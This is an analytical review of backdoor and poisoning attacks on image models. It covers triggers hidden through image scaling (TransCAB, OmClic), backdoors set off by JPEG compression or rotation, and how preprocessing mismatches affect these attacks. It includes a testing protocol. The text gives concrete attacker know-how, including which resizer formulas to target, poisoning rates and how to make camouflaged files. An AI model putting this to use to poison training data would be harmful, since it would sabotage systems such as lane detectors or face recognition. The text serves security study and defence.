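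The team repeated this for ten target classes and every combination of library and algorithm in the study, which covered nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing in OpenCV and TensorFlow, and nearest-neighbour resizing in Pillow. The average ASR was 75.66%, with a standard deviation of 6.96 percentage points. Accuracy on 2,000 other clean pictures fell from 95.70% to 93.48%, with a standard deviation of 0.39 points.

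Both measures are more generous than those in the CIFAR-10 experiments. An attack counted as successful if the target class was among the model's five most likely answers, and a clean picture counted as correctly classified if its true class was among them. An ordinary ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 classes, so a given class would be in the top five by chance only about 0.5% of the time. The ASR of 75.66% is far higher, so the model clearly learned the hidden trigger. But the model ranked the target class first for at most 75.66% of the pictures.

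The attacker also poisoned a large share of the fine-tuning data, about 15% (350 of 2,350 pictures). The team didn't report a matching run with visible boxes, so we can't tell how much hiding the trigger lowered the ASR, which was 75.66%. They also didn't report a run on clean pictures alone, so some of the 2.2-point drop in clean accuracy may come from the fine-tuning itself rather than the poison.

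The CIFAR-10 experiments are better evidence that hiding the trigger lowers the attack success rate only slightly, because they compare hidden and visible triggers directly. The VGG19 experiment also shows that a model can learn a hidden trigger from large photographs under several vulnerable resizers.

### Poisoning without a trigger

Quiring and Rieck also hid a clean-label attack that Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2018. This attack has no trigger and is not a backdoor in the sense used here. The attacker picks one particular test picture, such as a photograph of a dog, and wants the model to classify it as a cat.

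The attacker blends a faint copy of the dog, Z, into many correctly labelled cat pictures, X:

X′ = α · Z + (1 − α) · X

Quiring and Rieck set α to 0.3, so the blend is 30% dog and 70% cat. In the original attack, the faint dog is visible in the training pictures. The hidden version uses the blend as the hidden image and the normal cat picture as the cover image. The model learns to associate this dog with the label "cat", and the attacker later submits the dog photograph unchanged.

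The experiment covered 50 randomly chosen pairs of classes and varied the number of altered pictures. The attack succeeded more often as that number grew, and hiding the blend reduced the success rate only slightly. The blend was also better hidden than the black square. At full size, the blended dog was not noticeable even on close inspection.

This is because blending at 30% changes a pixel by at most about 77 brightness levels, whereas painting a white pixel black changes it by 255. If the resizer copies one pixel in 64, the average change across a block is at most 1.2 levels for the blend and 4 for the square. The blend also spreads its changes over the whole picture, while the square concentrates its strongest changes in one corner. Quiring and Rieck conclude that concealment helps most when the attacker hides a weak signal spread over a large area.

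Guo and colleagues mix up the two experiments in their survey. They explain the attack with a blended picture of a bird and a car, which fits the clean-label experiment, but the attack success rate they quote comes from the experiment with the black square.

### Hidden in training, visible in the street

Later work tested an attack that Quiring and Rieck had only described, in which the attacker hides the trigger in the training files and then puts a real object in front of a camera.

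*TransCAB* (2022) applied this to object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. The trigger was a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, and the goal was to make the detector miss anyone wearing it. The researchers photographed a person in the shirt, then erased that person from a copy of the picture. This retouched copy was the cover image, and its boxes correctly marked everything still visible. When the training code shrank the file, the person in the T-shirt reappeared without a box. The detector treats anything without a box as background, so it learned to ignore people wearing the shirt.

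The training set had 14,041 pictures, and poisoning only 20 of them (0.14%) gave an average attack success rate (ASR) above 80% on YOLOv4, a widely used detector. That average comes from 16 videos of people walking around in the shirt, with no image-scaling attack at that stage. Detection of ordinary objects stayed almost the same.

The ASR depended heavily on which 20 pictures were chosen. Among ten random selections, one reached an ASR of 94.26% and another only 58.99%. The weaker set contained more people photographed from behind, where the bear doesn't show. The researchers then chose pictures that mostly showed the front of the shirt and covered the scenes evenly, and reported three sets with ASRs of 89.95%, 94.26% and 90.83%. The 94.26% result matches the best random set, so it may be the same set counted again. The other two still suggest that careful selection helps, although the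 researchers developed and tested their selection rule on the same videos.

The erased copy is essential to this attack. When the researchers used unrelated pictures as covers, the boxes no longer matched the objects that appeared after shrinking. The detector still missed the wearer of the T-shirt, but it also missed other people and bicycles in the same frame. A second version of the attack, meant to make the detector label the wearer a dining table, failed almost completely with unrelated covers. In an object-detection dataset, the cover image therefore needs to look convincing and have labels that train the model as the attacker intends when paired with the hidden image.

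Han and colleagues used the same method on lane detection, which self-driving cars use to follow the road. Their trigger was a pair of traffic cones, one upright and one fallen, at a specific place beside the lane. The cover image showed a road turning right, with its lanes correctly labelled. The hidden image showed a road turning left, with the cones beside it. When the image was shrunk, the left turn appeared with the lane labels for the right turn. They also trained models with the two directions swapped.

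They tested four detection models and measured the angle between the true direction of travel and the predicted one. On pictures with cones, the average error was 0.7 to 4.3 degrees for clean models and 21.3 to 34.9 degrees for backdoored ones. On pictures without cones, the backdoored models did about as well as the clean ones. In a road test, an unmanned vehicle with a backdoored model turned left at a right-hand bend and hit the trees beside the road.

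These errors are strong evidence that the models learned the backdoor, but it's less certain that an inspector would have missed the poisoned pictures. Han and colleagues call them visually indistinguishable from clean ones. However, participants in the 2020 user study often noticed attack images made with a scaling ratio of 2 or with Pillow's bilinear method. One of the four models has that ratio, because the dataset's frames measure 1,280 by 720 pixels and the model takes inputs of 640 by 360. Another model used Pillow's bilinear method.

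## Which preprocessing settings must agree for the attack to work?

If an attacker hides a trigger through resizing, the trigger must reappear in the shrunken training images for the model to learn it (the planting condition). It must also reappear in the shrunken test image to activate the backdoor (the activation condition).

The attacker makes each poisoned file for a particular resizer (a combination of library, algorithm and output size), which they have to guess. The table shows what happens when the guess is right or wrong. In every row, the attacker has hidden the trigger in the training files.

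| Resizer that matches the attacker's guess | Does the model learn the trigger? | Visible trigger at test time | Hidden trigger at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and deployment | Yes | Works | Works |
| Training only | Yes | Usually works | Fails |
| Deployment only | No | Fails | Fails |
| Neither | No | Fails | Fails |

Backdoor experiments have measured only the top row. The other rows follow from the arithmetic of resizing, with some support from tests in which researchers shrank attack images and looked at the result without training a model.

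The bottom row applies even if training and deployment use the same software, because that software can preprocess images differently from the way the attacker expected. The model then trains on the cover image. In the face-recognition example, the cover image is a correctly labelled picture of the administrator, so the poison becomes an ordinary training example. In the dirty-label version, the cover image is a horse without the black square, still labelled "ship".

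"Usually works" in the second row allows for small changes in a visible trigger. A solid square still looks like a square after almost any resizer shrinks it, though its edges may be softer. So an attacker who leaves the trigger visible in the training files, as in one version of Quiring and Rieck's attack, doesn't need to know the training resizer. This reasoning doesn't cover backdoors that require a mismatch.

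### An example with eight pixels

Take a row of eight pixels, each with a brightness of 200, that the software shrinks to two. The attacker wants both output pixels to be black and sets pixels 2 and 6 to 0, counting from 0:

200, 200, **0**, 200, 200, 200, **0**, 200

| Resizing rule | Input pixels used | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour, centred, ties rounded up | 2 and 6 | 0, 0 |
| Nearest-neighbour, measured from the left edge | 0 and 4 | 200, 200 |
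| Nearest-neighbour, centred, ties rounded down | 1 and 5 | 200, 200 |
| Bilinear, centred, fixed width | 1–2 and 5–6 | 100, 100 |
| Area averaging | 0–3 and 4–7 | 150, 150 |

Three of these rules are called "nearest-neighbour", but only one of them produces the trigger. They differ in how they convert the position of an output pixel, p, into a position in the original row. With a scaling ratio β of 4, the edge rule computes p · β, which gives 0 and 4 for p = 0 and p = 1. The centred rule computes (p + 0.5) · β − 0.5, which gives 1.5 and 5.5. These last two positions are halfway between pixels, so the result depends on how the software rounds.

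The wrong resizer weakens the trigger more in a two-dimensional image than in one dimension. If the attacker blackens one pixel in each 4 by 4 block on a background of 200, fixed-width bilinear resizing gives 150, compared with 100 in one dimension. Area averaging gives about 188, compared with 150, which is close to the background. A model might still learn something from a trigger at 150, but it is much fainter than a black square.

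The libraries' documentation confirms this difference. According to PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.interpolate* page, its "nearest" mode matches OpenCV's standard nearest-neighbour method, which PyTorch's developers call "buggy", while its "nearest-exact" mode matches Pillow and scikit-image, another Python image library. OpenCV also has an exact mode, which gives the same result as Pillow, according to its *Geometric Image Transformations* page.

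These pages do not list pixel numbers, but each library's formula determines them. OpenCV's standard method takes the whole-number part of p · β, so it reads pixels 0 and 4. *Nearest Neighbour Interpolation*, a blog post, also describes dropping the fraction. Pillow takes the whole-number part of (p + 0.5) · β, so it reads pixels 2 and 6. The attacker's row therefore turns black in Pillow but stays at 200 in OpenCV.

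Deployment software adds more variants when developers build the resizing step into the model file. TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running trained models, defaults to the edge formula with rounding down, according to its documentation, which selects pixels 0 and 4. ONNX, a file format for moving models between frameworks, defaults to the centred formula, according to Huawei's documentation for its AI accelerators, and to rounding ties down, according to the ONNX *Resize* documentation. Together, these defaults select pixels 1 and 5. Huawei's accelerators support only rounding ties up for nearest-neighbour resizing, which selects pixels 2 and 6. Moving a model to other hardware could therefore make a hidden test trigger appear or disappear.

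### The same name can mean different results

The resizer's output must match, and methods with the same name can produce different outputs, as Pillow's and OpenCV's bilinear methods do. Stept, in *Super-Resolution Research, Part 2*, sent the same resizing request to four libraries and found differences of up to 21 decibels in peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of how closely two images agree.

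Differently named settings can also give almost the same output. A test script by NicolasHug (2024) compares torchvision, OpenCV and Pillow on images of random noise, a demanding test because neighbouring pixels are unrelated. For bilinear resizing without anti-aliasing, the script requires torchvision and OpenCV to agree within one brightness level out of 255 at every pixel. It sets the same limit between Pillow and torchvision with anti-aliasing on. An attack image made for OpenCV's bilinear method should therefore still work after a switch to torchvision with anti-aliasing off, but not after a switch to Pillow.

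Even the "exact" nearest-neighbour modes may not match perfectly. The script requires the standard modes of torchvision and OpenCV to produce identical output, but it allows up to 5% of values to differ between torchvision's exact mode and Pillow. Differences on that scale would remove a few pixels from a hidden square but leave most of it intact.

### OmClic: one file for several output sizes

A developer can also choose a different output size, which changes the scaling ratio and so which pixels the resizer reads. *TransCAB* suggests using a separate set of poisoned pictures for each likely size. YOLOv4 has three common input sizes, so the attacker would need three sets of 20 pictures, or about 0.42% of the training data instead of 0.14%. The 0.42% figure is a calculation and does not come from a test of all three sets together.

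Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning*, instead put hidden images for several sizes into one file. For a cover image S, a change Δ and hidden images T₁ to Tₖ, their method solves this problem:

minimise ‖Δ‖ + ‖scale₁(S + Δ) − T₁‖ + … + ‖scaleₖ(S + Δ) − Tₖ‖

subject to 0 ≤ S + Δ ≤ 255 at every input pixel.

The first term keeps the file close to the cover image. Each other term pulls one shrunken version towards its hidden image. The earlier method by Xiao and colleagues required the shrunken picture to match its hidden image within a strict tolerance, and they found that adding more hidden images often left no solution. OmClic allows an imperfect match because nobody is expected to look at the shrunken picture, and the model only has to recognise the trigger.

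The new method is also faster because it solves one problem per colour channel instead of one per row or column. Hiding a 114 by 114 picture in a 448 by 448 one took 67 seconds, compared with 1,893 for the older method.

#### A different resizing function removed the hidden picture

Wang and colleagues prepared a landscape picture for nearest-neighbour resizing to two output sizes. Nearest-neighbour resizing revealed the hidden image, but Lanczos resizing produced a small copy of the cover image. They report that in all their experiments, the effect occurred only when the attacker and the user chose the same resizing function.

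This is direct evidence that the wrong resizing function removes the hidden content, but the researchers looked only at the resized pictures and did not train backdoored models with the wrong function. The two functions they describe are also very different, since nearest-neighbour copies a single pixel and Lanczos averages over many. Functions with nearly identical outputs would probably be interchangeable for the attack.

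Each term in the formula can use a different function, so an attacker could in principle prepare one file for several resizers. In the eight-pixel row, blackening pixels 0 and 4 as well as 2 and 6 would work for both Pillow and OpenCV. In a two-dimensional picture, this would double the average darkening of each 4 by 4 block, from 12.5 to 25 levels. OmClic's experiments varied the output size but did not test a file prepared for several resizers.

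#### Each added size makes the change easier to see

The team measured how closely the attack image resembled its cover using structural similarity, a score on which identical pictures get 1. With face pictures and output sizes of 64, 96 and 114 pixels, they found:

| Cover image | One hidden image | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 448 by 448 | 0.742 | 0.565 | 0.472 |
| 1,024 by 1,024 | 0.905 | 0.755 | 0.662 |

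The number of pixels the attacker must control explains most of this pattern. With nearest-neighbour resizing, targeting all three sizes requires control of up to 13% of the pixels in the smaller cover, but only 2.5% in the larger one. Some input pixels also affect the output at more than one size. The colours required for each size are similar if the hidden images show the same scene, but conflict if they show different animals, which probably helps explain the visible flaws that the team saw in such a case.

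Wang and colleagues describe the changes as almost imperceptible, even for five sizes at once. They didn't test this on people, and their own measurements give reason to doubt it. For three hidden faces in a 448 by 448 cover, the reported signal-to-noise ratio corresponds to a typical error of about 27 brightness levels per pixel. For animal pictures, the similarity score fell to 0.38.

#### Backdoor results by dataset and model

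For the backdoor experiments, the team hid images inside correctly labelled images of the target class. Each hidden image had a blue square in its bottom left corner. The team prepared each file for output sizes of 96, 112 and 224 pixels. They then fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, repeated each experiment ten times and averaged the results. The square was plainly visible at test time.

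| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Model | ASR at all three sizes | Accuracy of a clean model at 224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 60 | 4,921 | ResNet18 | 100% | 95.7% |
| STL (objects) | 10 | 5,000 | ResNet18 | 100% | 92.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (subset) | 10 | 5,000 | ResNet18 | 100% | 89.1% |
| PubFig (faces) | 60 | 4,921 | VGG16 | Same as visible poison | – |
| Caltech256 (objects) | 256 | 24,480 | DenseNet121 | Same as visible poison | 91.3% |

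"Visible poison" is an ordinary dirty-label attack with the same square, run for comparison. Clean accuracy also stayed close to that of the comparison models. On PubFig, clean accuracy was 91.6% at 96 pixels, 92.5% at 112 and 95.8% at 224. The increase comes from the larger input size, since the clean model scored almost the same at 224.

The poisoned PubFig pictures also worked on VGG16, so they don't depend on one architecture. Wang and colleagues claim the same for DenseNet121, but their results for that network come from Caltech256, a different set of pictures.

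The PubFig attack used 59 poisoned pictures, or 1.2% of the training set. With 30 pictures (0.61%), the attack success rate at 224 pixels was still 95.4%. According to the paper's introduction, six pictures are enough for face recognition, but the smallest number in the poisoning-rate experiment is 20. The target person had only 90 pictures in total, so 59 poisoned ones would make up a large part of what an inspector sees under that name.

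In a further test, the team limited the backdoor to one person. They hid 50 pictures of that person in sunglasses inside pictures of the target, and added ordinary, correctly labelled pictures of other people in sunglasses. With ten of these ordinary pictures, the sunglasses fooled the model 97.2% of the time when the chosen person wore them and 1.7% of the time when anyone else did. With 50 ordinary pictures, the rates fell to 75.8% and 0.6%.

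The experiments show convincingly that one set of files can plant a backdoor at any of three output sizes, but the files would have been hard to hide from an inspector. Shrinking 448 pixels to 224 only halves the width, which leaves the attacker few spare pixels. If these runs used nearest-neighbour resizing, as the visual tests did, the attacker would have to control up to 36% of each file's pixels to cover all three sizes. In two datasets, the poisoned files were also much larger than the others. STL pictures measure 96 by 96 pixels and Tiny-ImageNet pictures 64 by 64, so sorting the files by size would have exposed every poisoned one.

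### Scaling ratio and learning in TransCAB

The object-detection study *TransCAB* directly compares scaling ratios. When the attack image was five times the size of the hidden one, the person in the bear T-shirt was hard to see. At three times the size, the person was faintly visible on close inspection. Allowing a looser match between the shrunken image and the hidden one left visible flaws in the shrunken image. The researchers judged these example images by eye, but the results are consistent with the arithmetic and with OmClic's similarity scores.

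Because the developer chooses the output size, a high ratio can require a very large image. To reach a ratio of 5, an image must be 3,040 pixels wide for a detector that takes 608 by 608 inputs, but only 1,120 pixels wide for a classifier that takes 224 by 224 inputs. Very large images may stand out in a dataset of smaller ones.

*TransCAB* also shows that a matching input size does not guarantee a strong backdoor. At 512 by 512 pixels, 20 poisoned pictures gave an ASR of 95.19% on YOLOv4 but only 36.08% on CenterNet, a detector with a different design. A mismatched resizer is probably not the cause, because poisoned pictures made for CenterNet reached an ASR of 99.02% on YOLOv4 in the reverse test. CenterNet seems to need more poisoned examples, since its ASR rose to 98.34% when 0.5% of the training data was poisoned. The planting condition ensures that the trigger reaches the model, but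 how well the model learns it depends on the model and the number of poisoned examples.

### Cropping and flipping before resizing

The order of preprocessing steps matters as much as the resizer. If the code shrinks the picture first, the hidden trigger appears before any crop or flip. The crop may cut the trigger off, and the flip will move it to the other side, but neither breaks it up.

Cropping before shrinking is more damaging to the attack. For example, the eight-pixel pattern might continue along a longer row, with black pixels at 2, 6, 10 and so on, and the code might cut out eight pixels before shrinking them. If the cut starts at pixel 4, Pillow's nearest-neighbour rule reads pixels 6 and 10, and both output pixels are black. If it starts at pixel 1, the rule reads pixels 3 and 7, and both output pixels are 200. Only one starting point in four preserves the pattern, or one in sixteen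 for a two-dimensional picture.

A crop of random size also changes the scaling ratio, so the pixels the resizer samples only sometimes line up with the altered ones. About one output pixel in sixteen turns dark, and the trigger becomes scattered dots.

Flipping first can have a similar effect. In the mirrored row, the black pixels are at 1 and 5, so Pillow reads 200 both times. At an odd whole-number ratio such as 5, the trigger survives because each block has a single middle pixel that stays in the middle after a flip.

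Cropping before resizing is a serious obstacle for the attacker because developers who train ImageNet classifiers usually take a random crop and then resize it. A file designed for a resizer that shrinks the whole picture should rarely show its trigger in such a pipeline. This prediction is based on arithmetic, since OmClic's experiments did not isolate the effect of cropping. The attack in *TransCAB* still worked on detectors trained with random flips and changes of scale and proportions, but the training code probably shrank each picture to the fixed input size before making those changes.

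### Changed normalisation constants

Normalisation comes after resizing and treats every pixel in a colour channel the same way, so it can't affect which pixels the resizer reads. An attacker who hides a black square doesn't need to know the normalisation constants to plant the backdoor. But if the constants change between training and deployment, the deployed model receives a trigger with different pixel values from the one it learned.

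Preprocessing code first rescales brightness to between 0 and 1, then subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. Two sets of these constants are common. With the ImageNet mean and standard deviation for red, 0.485 and 0.229, black becomes −2.12 and white becomes 2.25. With 0.5 for both constants, black becomes −1 and white becomes 1. If a model trained with the first set runs with the second, the whole picture, including the trigger, has less than half the contrast it had in training. A large black square may still activate the backdoor, but *OmClic* and *TransCAB* did not measure this.

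Triggers that rely on exact pixel values are more fragile. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2024) found this in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification*, where the attacker edits the network itself instead of poisoning the data. An added component multiplies each rescaled pixel value by 10,000, rounds it and checks whether nearly all the results are even. The attacker can make them even by changing pixels by at most one brightness level.

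Subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation scrambles this pattern of odd and even numbers, so the backdoor can fail if the user adds that step. Ma and colleagues had the component search for a standard deviation that restores the pattern. This worked on CIFAR-10, where adding the trigger to all test images of one class lowered overall accuracy from 91% to 83%, but not on simpler datasets of digits. A trigger hidden by resizing doesn't have this weakness, because the model learns to recognise a shape and can tolerate some change in its values.

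### What the attacker has to guess

Wang and colleagues and *TransCAB* both assume that the attacker knows the model's input size, on the grounds that popular models have only a few common sizes. Wang and colleagues list five for ResNet, from 112 to 560 pixels, and three for VGG. Both attacks fail if the developer chooses an unusual size, even if the attacker has used OmClic to prepare a file for several common sizes.

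The resizing function is harder to guess than the input size. *TransCAB* lists common settings for YOLOv4 that include linear and area resizing from both OpenCV and Pillow, and these four functions use different pixels or weights. Combined with three input sizes, they give twelve possible settings, not counting cropping. If the attacker divided 60 poisoned pictures evenly among the twelve, the trigger would appear in only five under the developer's actual settings.

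An attacker can test a deployed system's preprocessing by sending it pictures, as Xiao and colleagues did with the commercial services. An outsider usually can't test a training pipeline this way, and the attacker often has to supply the poisoned files before the developer has chosen the settings. The attacker can probe an earlier version of the product and hope that the developer trains the next model with the same preprocessing, but this fails if the developer wrote the training and deployment pipelines separately.

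Suppose the attacker has a 70% chance of guessing the training settings correctly and an independent 70% chance of guessing the deployment settings correctly. An attack with a visible test trigger depends only on the training settings, so the attacker has a 70% chance of getting the required settings right. With a hidden trigger, which depends on both, the chance falls to 49%. The gap is smaller if the two pipelines share code, because a correct guess about one is probably correct for the other.

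## Can a change in preprocessing be what activates the backdoor?

A change in preprocessing can activate a backdoor, and the best evidence comes from JPEG compression. Researchers have trained classifiers that work normally on uncompressed pictures but assign almost every picture to the target class after JPEG compression. Direct evidence is missing for resizing.

A change in preprocessing can activate two kinds of backdoor. One kind also needs a trigger in the picture. For example, a road-sign classifier might correctly recognise a stop sign with a yellow square on it in the developer's tests, but label the same sign "speed limit" once the product preprocesses the image differently.

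A change in preprocessing could activate a backdoor by itself, without a trigger in the picture. Different resizers leave different amounts of blur or aliasing, and a model could learn to associate the pattern left by one resizer with the target class. If the product used that resizer, the model would assign every picture to that class. An attacker might use this to sabotage a product, but users would notice the failure almost at once.

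### How to test for a mismatch-activated backdoor

A tester needs to run the same pictures, with and without the suspected trigger, through the model under both the training and the changed preprocessing, and count how many pictures from other classes the model assigns to the target class in each case. They repeat the measurements on a clean model, ideally one with the same architecture and the same training data minus the poison. The table shows how often each kind of model should choose the target class.

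| Picture | Preprocessing | Ordinary backdoor | Trigger-and-change backdoor | Change-only backdoor | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | As in training | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Trigger | As in training | Often | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| No trigger | Changed | Rarely | Rarely | Often | Usually rarely |
| Trigger | Changed | Usually often | Often | Often | Usually rarely |

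A drop in accuracy under changed preprocessing doesn't prove that the change activated a backdoor, because ordinary mismatches also cause errors. The errors must also concentrate on the target class. Suppose a change lowers a clean model's accuracy from 95% to 90% on ten equal classes. If the errors spread evenly, each class wrongly receives only about 1.1% of the pictures from the other classes, whereas a model with concentrated errors might send 60% of them to one class.

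But errors don't always spread evenly. Blur might cause even a clean model to classify many animals as frogs. If the clean model classifies 30% of the blurred pictures as frogs and the suspect model classifies 60% of them as frogs, only the extra 30 percentage points are evidence of a backdoor. A tester who doesn't know the target class has to be especially careful, because some class will always receive the most errors.

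*Just Rotate it* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows why a backdoored model should be compared with a clean one. The paper describes an object detector trained to overlook bottles turned by a certain angle. The backdoored detector missed 94.9% of bottles turned by 90 degrees, but a clean detector missed 79.7% of them. At 30 degrees, the figures were 92.0% and 49.1%. The backdoor therefore added about 43 percentage points at 30 degrees and only 15 at 90 degrees, although the attack success rate was higher at 90.

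### A backdoor that JPEG compression activates

In *Conditional Backdoor Attack via JPEG Compression*, Duan, Hua and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor that a change in preprocessing activates on its own. JPEG compression discards detail by dividing each frequency coefficient by a number from a quantisation table and rounding the result. With a table entry of 4, a coefficient of 9 becomes 2.25, which rounds to 2, and the decoder multiplies this by 4 to get 8. With a table entry of 20, the same coefficient rounds to 0 and the detail is lost. Fine detail usually has small coefficients, so it is lost first.

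During training, the attacker makes a compressed copy B(x) of each picture x and trains the model f to minimise

L = ℓ(f(x), y) + ℓ(f(B(x)), yₜ)

where y is the correct label, yₜ is the target class and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The first term teaches the model to classify uncompressed pictures correctly. The second teaches it to assign compressed ones to the target class.

The attacker adjusts the model's weights and two quantisation tables, one for brightness and one for colour, at the same time. Rounding would normally prevent this, because a tiny change in a table entry usually leaves the rounded result unchanged, so training has no useful gradient for adjusting the tables. Duan and colleagues therefore replaced rounding with a smooth approximation when they calculated the adjustments.

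Adjusting the tables made the backdoor respond to JPEG compression in general. When the researchers used the standard tables for quality 90 throughout training, the model still assigned 99.99% of the poisoned pictures to the target class, but it responded much less to other JPEG settings because it had learned the traces of one particular table. When table entries could range from 2 to 15, the attack success rate on traffic signs averaged 99.67% across JPEG qualities from 10 to 90. Raising the lower limit to 5 cut it to 33.37%.

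The main experiments used handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and celebrity faces sorted into eight classes (CelebA). The researchers compressed ordinary test pictures with standard JPEG software, without adding any other trigger.

| Dataset | Accuracy of clean model, uncompressed | Accuracy of backdoored model, uncompressed | ASR after JPEG | "ASR" after JPEG 2000, colour reduction or noise |
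|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.67% | 99.40% | Above 97.5% | 9.84% |
| GTSRB | 99.52% | 99.48% | Above 97.5% | 0.55% |
| CelebA | 79.14% | 78.60% | Above 97.5% | 28.08% |

The lowest ASRs were at quality 90, where compression barely alters the picture. At every lower quality tested, the ASR was above 99%.

The paper's main text gives no ASR for uncompressed pictures, but the accuracy figures limit how high it could be. On GTSRB, the backdoored model misclassified only 0.52% of uncompressed pictures, so it can't have wrongly assigned more than that to the target class. The limit is much looser on CelebA, where the model misclassified 21.4%.

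The main text also doesn't report how a clean model behaves after JPEG compression. This is a gap in the test, but ordinary compression damage could hardly explain the result on traffic signs. It would have to make the model assign nearly all the signs from 42 classes to the remaining one, even at a quality where the pictures look almost unchanged.

The last column of the table shows how selective the backdoor was. JPEG 2000 also discards fine detail, but it uses a different mathematical transform and did not activate the backdoor. The rates in that column probably include the target class's own pictures, which would explain the roughly 10% on MNIST. Three such different changes gave exactly the same rate on each dataset, which is a little strange because noise usually alters at least a few predictions.

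Duan and colleagues assume an attacker with full control, who trains the model and delivers it to a customer. The customer could test the model on uncompressed images, find nothing wrong, and then deploy it in a product that compresses uploads. The attacker could also compress an image before submitting it. JPEG compression would then be an ordinary trigger, although the model would respond the same way in both cases.

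Because JPEG is so common, users could easily activate the backdoor by accident. The researchers therefore also built a trigger-and-change version, which activates only when a picture containing a secret trigger is JPEG-compressed. They report that it worked but give no numbers in the main text.

It's also unclear how often everyday JPEG files would activate the change-only version. CelebA's pictures are JPEG files, yet the backdoor stayed inactive on them until the researchers compressed them again. This is probably because shrinking a picture after decoding removes most of the fine traces that compression left. A product that compresses a large photograph and then shrinks it might therefore not activate the backdoor, but one that compresses the picture after shrinking it probably would.

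### Compression as a trigger in poisoned data

An attacker can plant a compression backdoor without controlling training. In *Everyone Can Attack*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) saved some training images as JPEG or WebP files and changed their labels to the target class. With 1% of the data poisoned, JPEG compression gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 88% on MNIST and 99% to 100% on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CelebA. On CIFAR-10, about 50 poisoned images (0.1%) were enough for an ASR near 100% with heavy compression (quality 30).

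The attack also worked on CIFAR-10 when the compressed training images kept their correct labels. The researchers compressed 10% of the target class, or 1% of the whole dataset, and again reached a success rate of nearly 100% at quality 30. Compression damages ordinary features across the whole image, which may explain why the model relied on the compression traces instead.

Results were mixed when the deployed system used a different compression format from the trigger. A model trained with JPEG as the trigger had an ASR of 41% on CIFAR-10 when the test pictures were WebP files. With WebP as the trigger and JPEG test pictures, the ASR was 92%. Yang and colleagues suggest that WebP leaves fainter traces, so a model trained to detect them will also detect JPEG's stronger ones.

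They did not test clean models on compressed pictures. This matters little for results near 100%, but more for weaker ones. On CelebA, changing from JPEG to WebP gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 42%, while the preprocessing changes that failed to activate Duan and colleagues' backdoor still gave an ASR of 28%. If both teams chose the same target class, the trigger's real effect was fairly small.

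In these experiments, the attacker compressed the test pictures. A product that compresses all incoming pictures would do this automatically, turning the attack into a change-only backdoor. However, for the attack to work, the model has to be trained on mostly uncompressed pictures with correct labels and compressed ones with the target label. If the developer compresses the whole dataset before training, the difference between the two groups may disappear.

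### When every picture goes through compression before training

Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, studied what happens when clean and poisoned pictures go through the same lossy compression on the way to the developer. Many triggers that people can't see consist of faint, fine detail, which lossy compression discards. Most of their tests used a codec (compression software) based on a neural network.

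The team then restored the triggers by changing how the pictures were compressed. Some codecs let the sender assign more data to chosen regions, which keeps those regions sharper. The attacker marks the regions where the poisoned picture has the most fine detail, so that more of the trigger survives. The developer can decode the result with ordinary software. The attack success rates on CIFAR-10 were:

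| Attack | What the trigger changes | ASR after ordinary compression | ASR after restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | Faint frequency patterns | 12.53% | 94.91% |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 77.58% | 98.43% |
| BppAttack | Fewer colour levels | 44.17% | 96.23% |
| Duan and colleagues | JPEG-like loss of detail | 27.10% | 98.20% |

The first three rows are for a ResNet18, where warping survived compression fairly well. On MobileNetV2, a smaller network, warping's ASR was only 16.74% before restoration. Two clean-label attacks also failed on traffic signs, with ASRs of 10.04% and 17.27%, and restoration raised them only to 45.24% and 50.26%.

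Compressing the images before training stopped Duan and colleagues' backdoor from working, even though compression is its trigger. On CelebA, its attack success rate was 28.62%, almost the same as the 28.08% for their failed triggers. A model needs uncompressed images for comparison to learn a compression trigger, and compressing the training data left none.

The restored attacks may rely partly on a new trigger, because sharpening chosen regions leaves its own pattern, which the model could learn. To prevent this, Li and colleagues compressed clean pictures with region maps borrowed from poisoned ones. When they removed the original triggers but kept the maps, the ASR was still between 40.76% and 48.00%, compared with 83.77% to 93.85% for the complete attacks. With neither the trigger nor the map, it was below 1%. The researchers conclude that their method mainly preserves the original trigger,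 but the region map alone accounts for roughly half of the success rate.

Their other attack uses such a pattern directly as the trigger. The attacker compresses clean images evenly and poisoned ones in a checkerboard of sharper and slightly less sharp squares. The attack's success rate was at least 99.9% on all three datasets, and it also worked with conventional codecs such as JPEG 2000 (99.56%). The changes are hard to see, but a simple detector trained on the 8 by 8 checkerboard identified it with 71.0% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

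Neither attack involves a dormant backdoor that becomes active because preprocessing changes at deployment. Training and test pictures go through the same codec, and the attacker controls how it encodes them. A further change can even break the restored triggers. When the finished traffic-sign pictures were compressed again as JPEGs at the default quality, the restored FTrojan attack's success rate fell to 17.87%, while the 8 by 8 checkerboard's was still 88.87%. The study shows that compression can stop a backdoor from being planted, and that an attacker who controls the encoder can get around this.

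### Rotation as a trigger

Rotation is another ordinary image operation that can act as a trigger. Wu and colleagues rotated training pictures by a fixed angle and changed their labels. Rotating a picture normally leaves black triangles in the corners, and a model could learn those instead of the rotation. To prevent this, they started from larger pictures and cropped the corners away.

On GTSRB, four stop-sign images rotated by 45 degrees and labelled "speed limit 20" (0.01% of the training data) were enough to give an attack success rate (ASR) of 69.25% on other stop signs rotated by that angle. Poisoning 0.05% of the data raised the ASR to 90.00%. When the attacker used signs from many classes, reaching an ASR of 80.68% required poisoning 1% of the data. Accuracy on upright signs stayed within one percentage point of the clean model's. Rotating signs by 15 degrees worked less well, probably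 because ordinary photographs often show slightly tilted signs.

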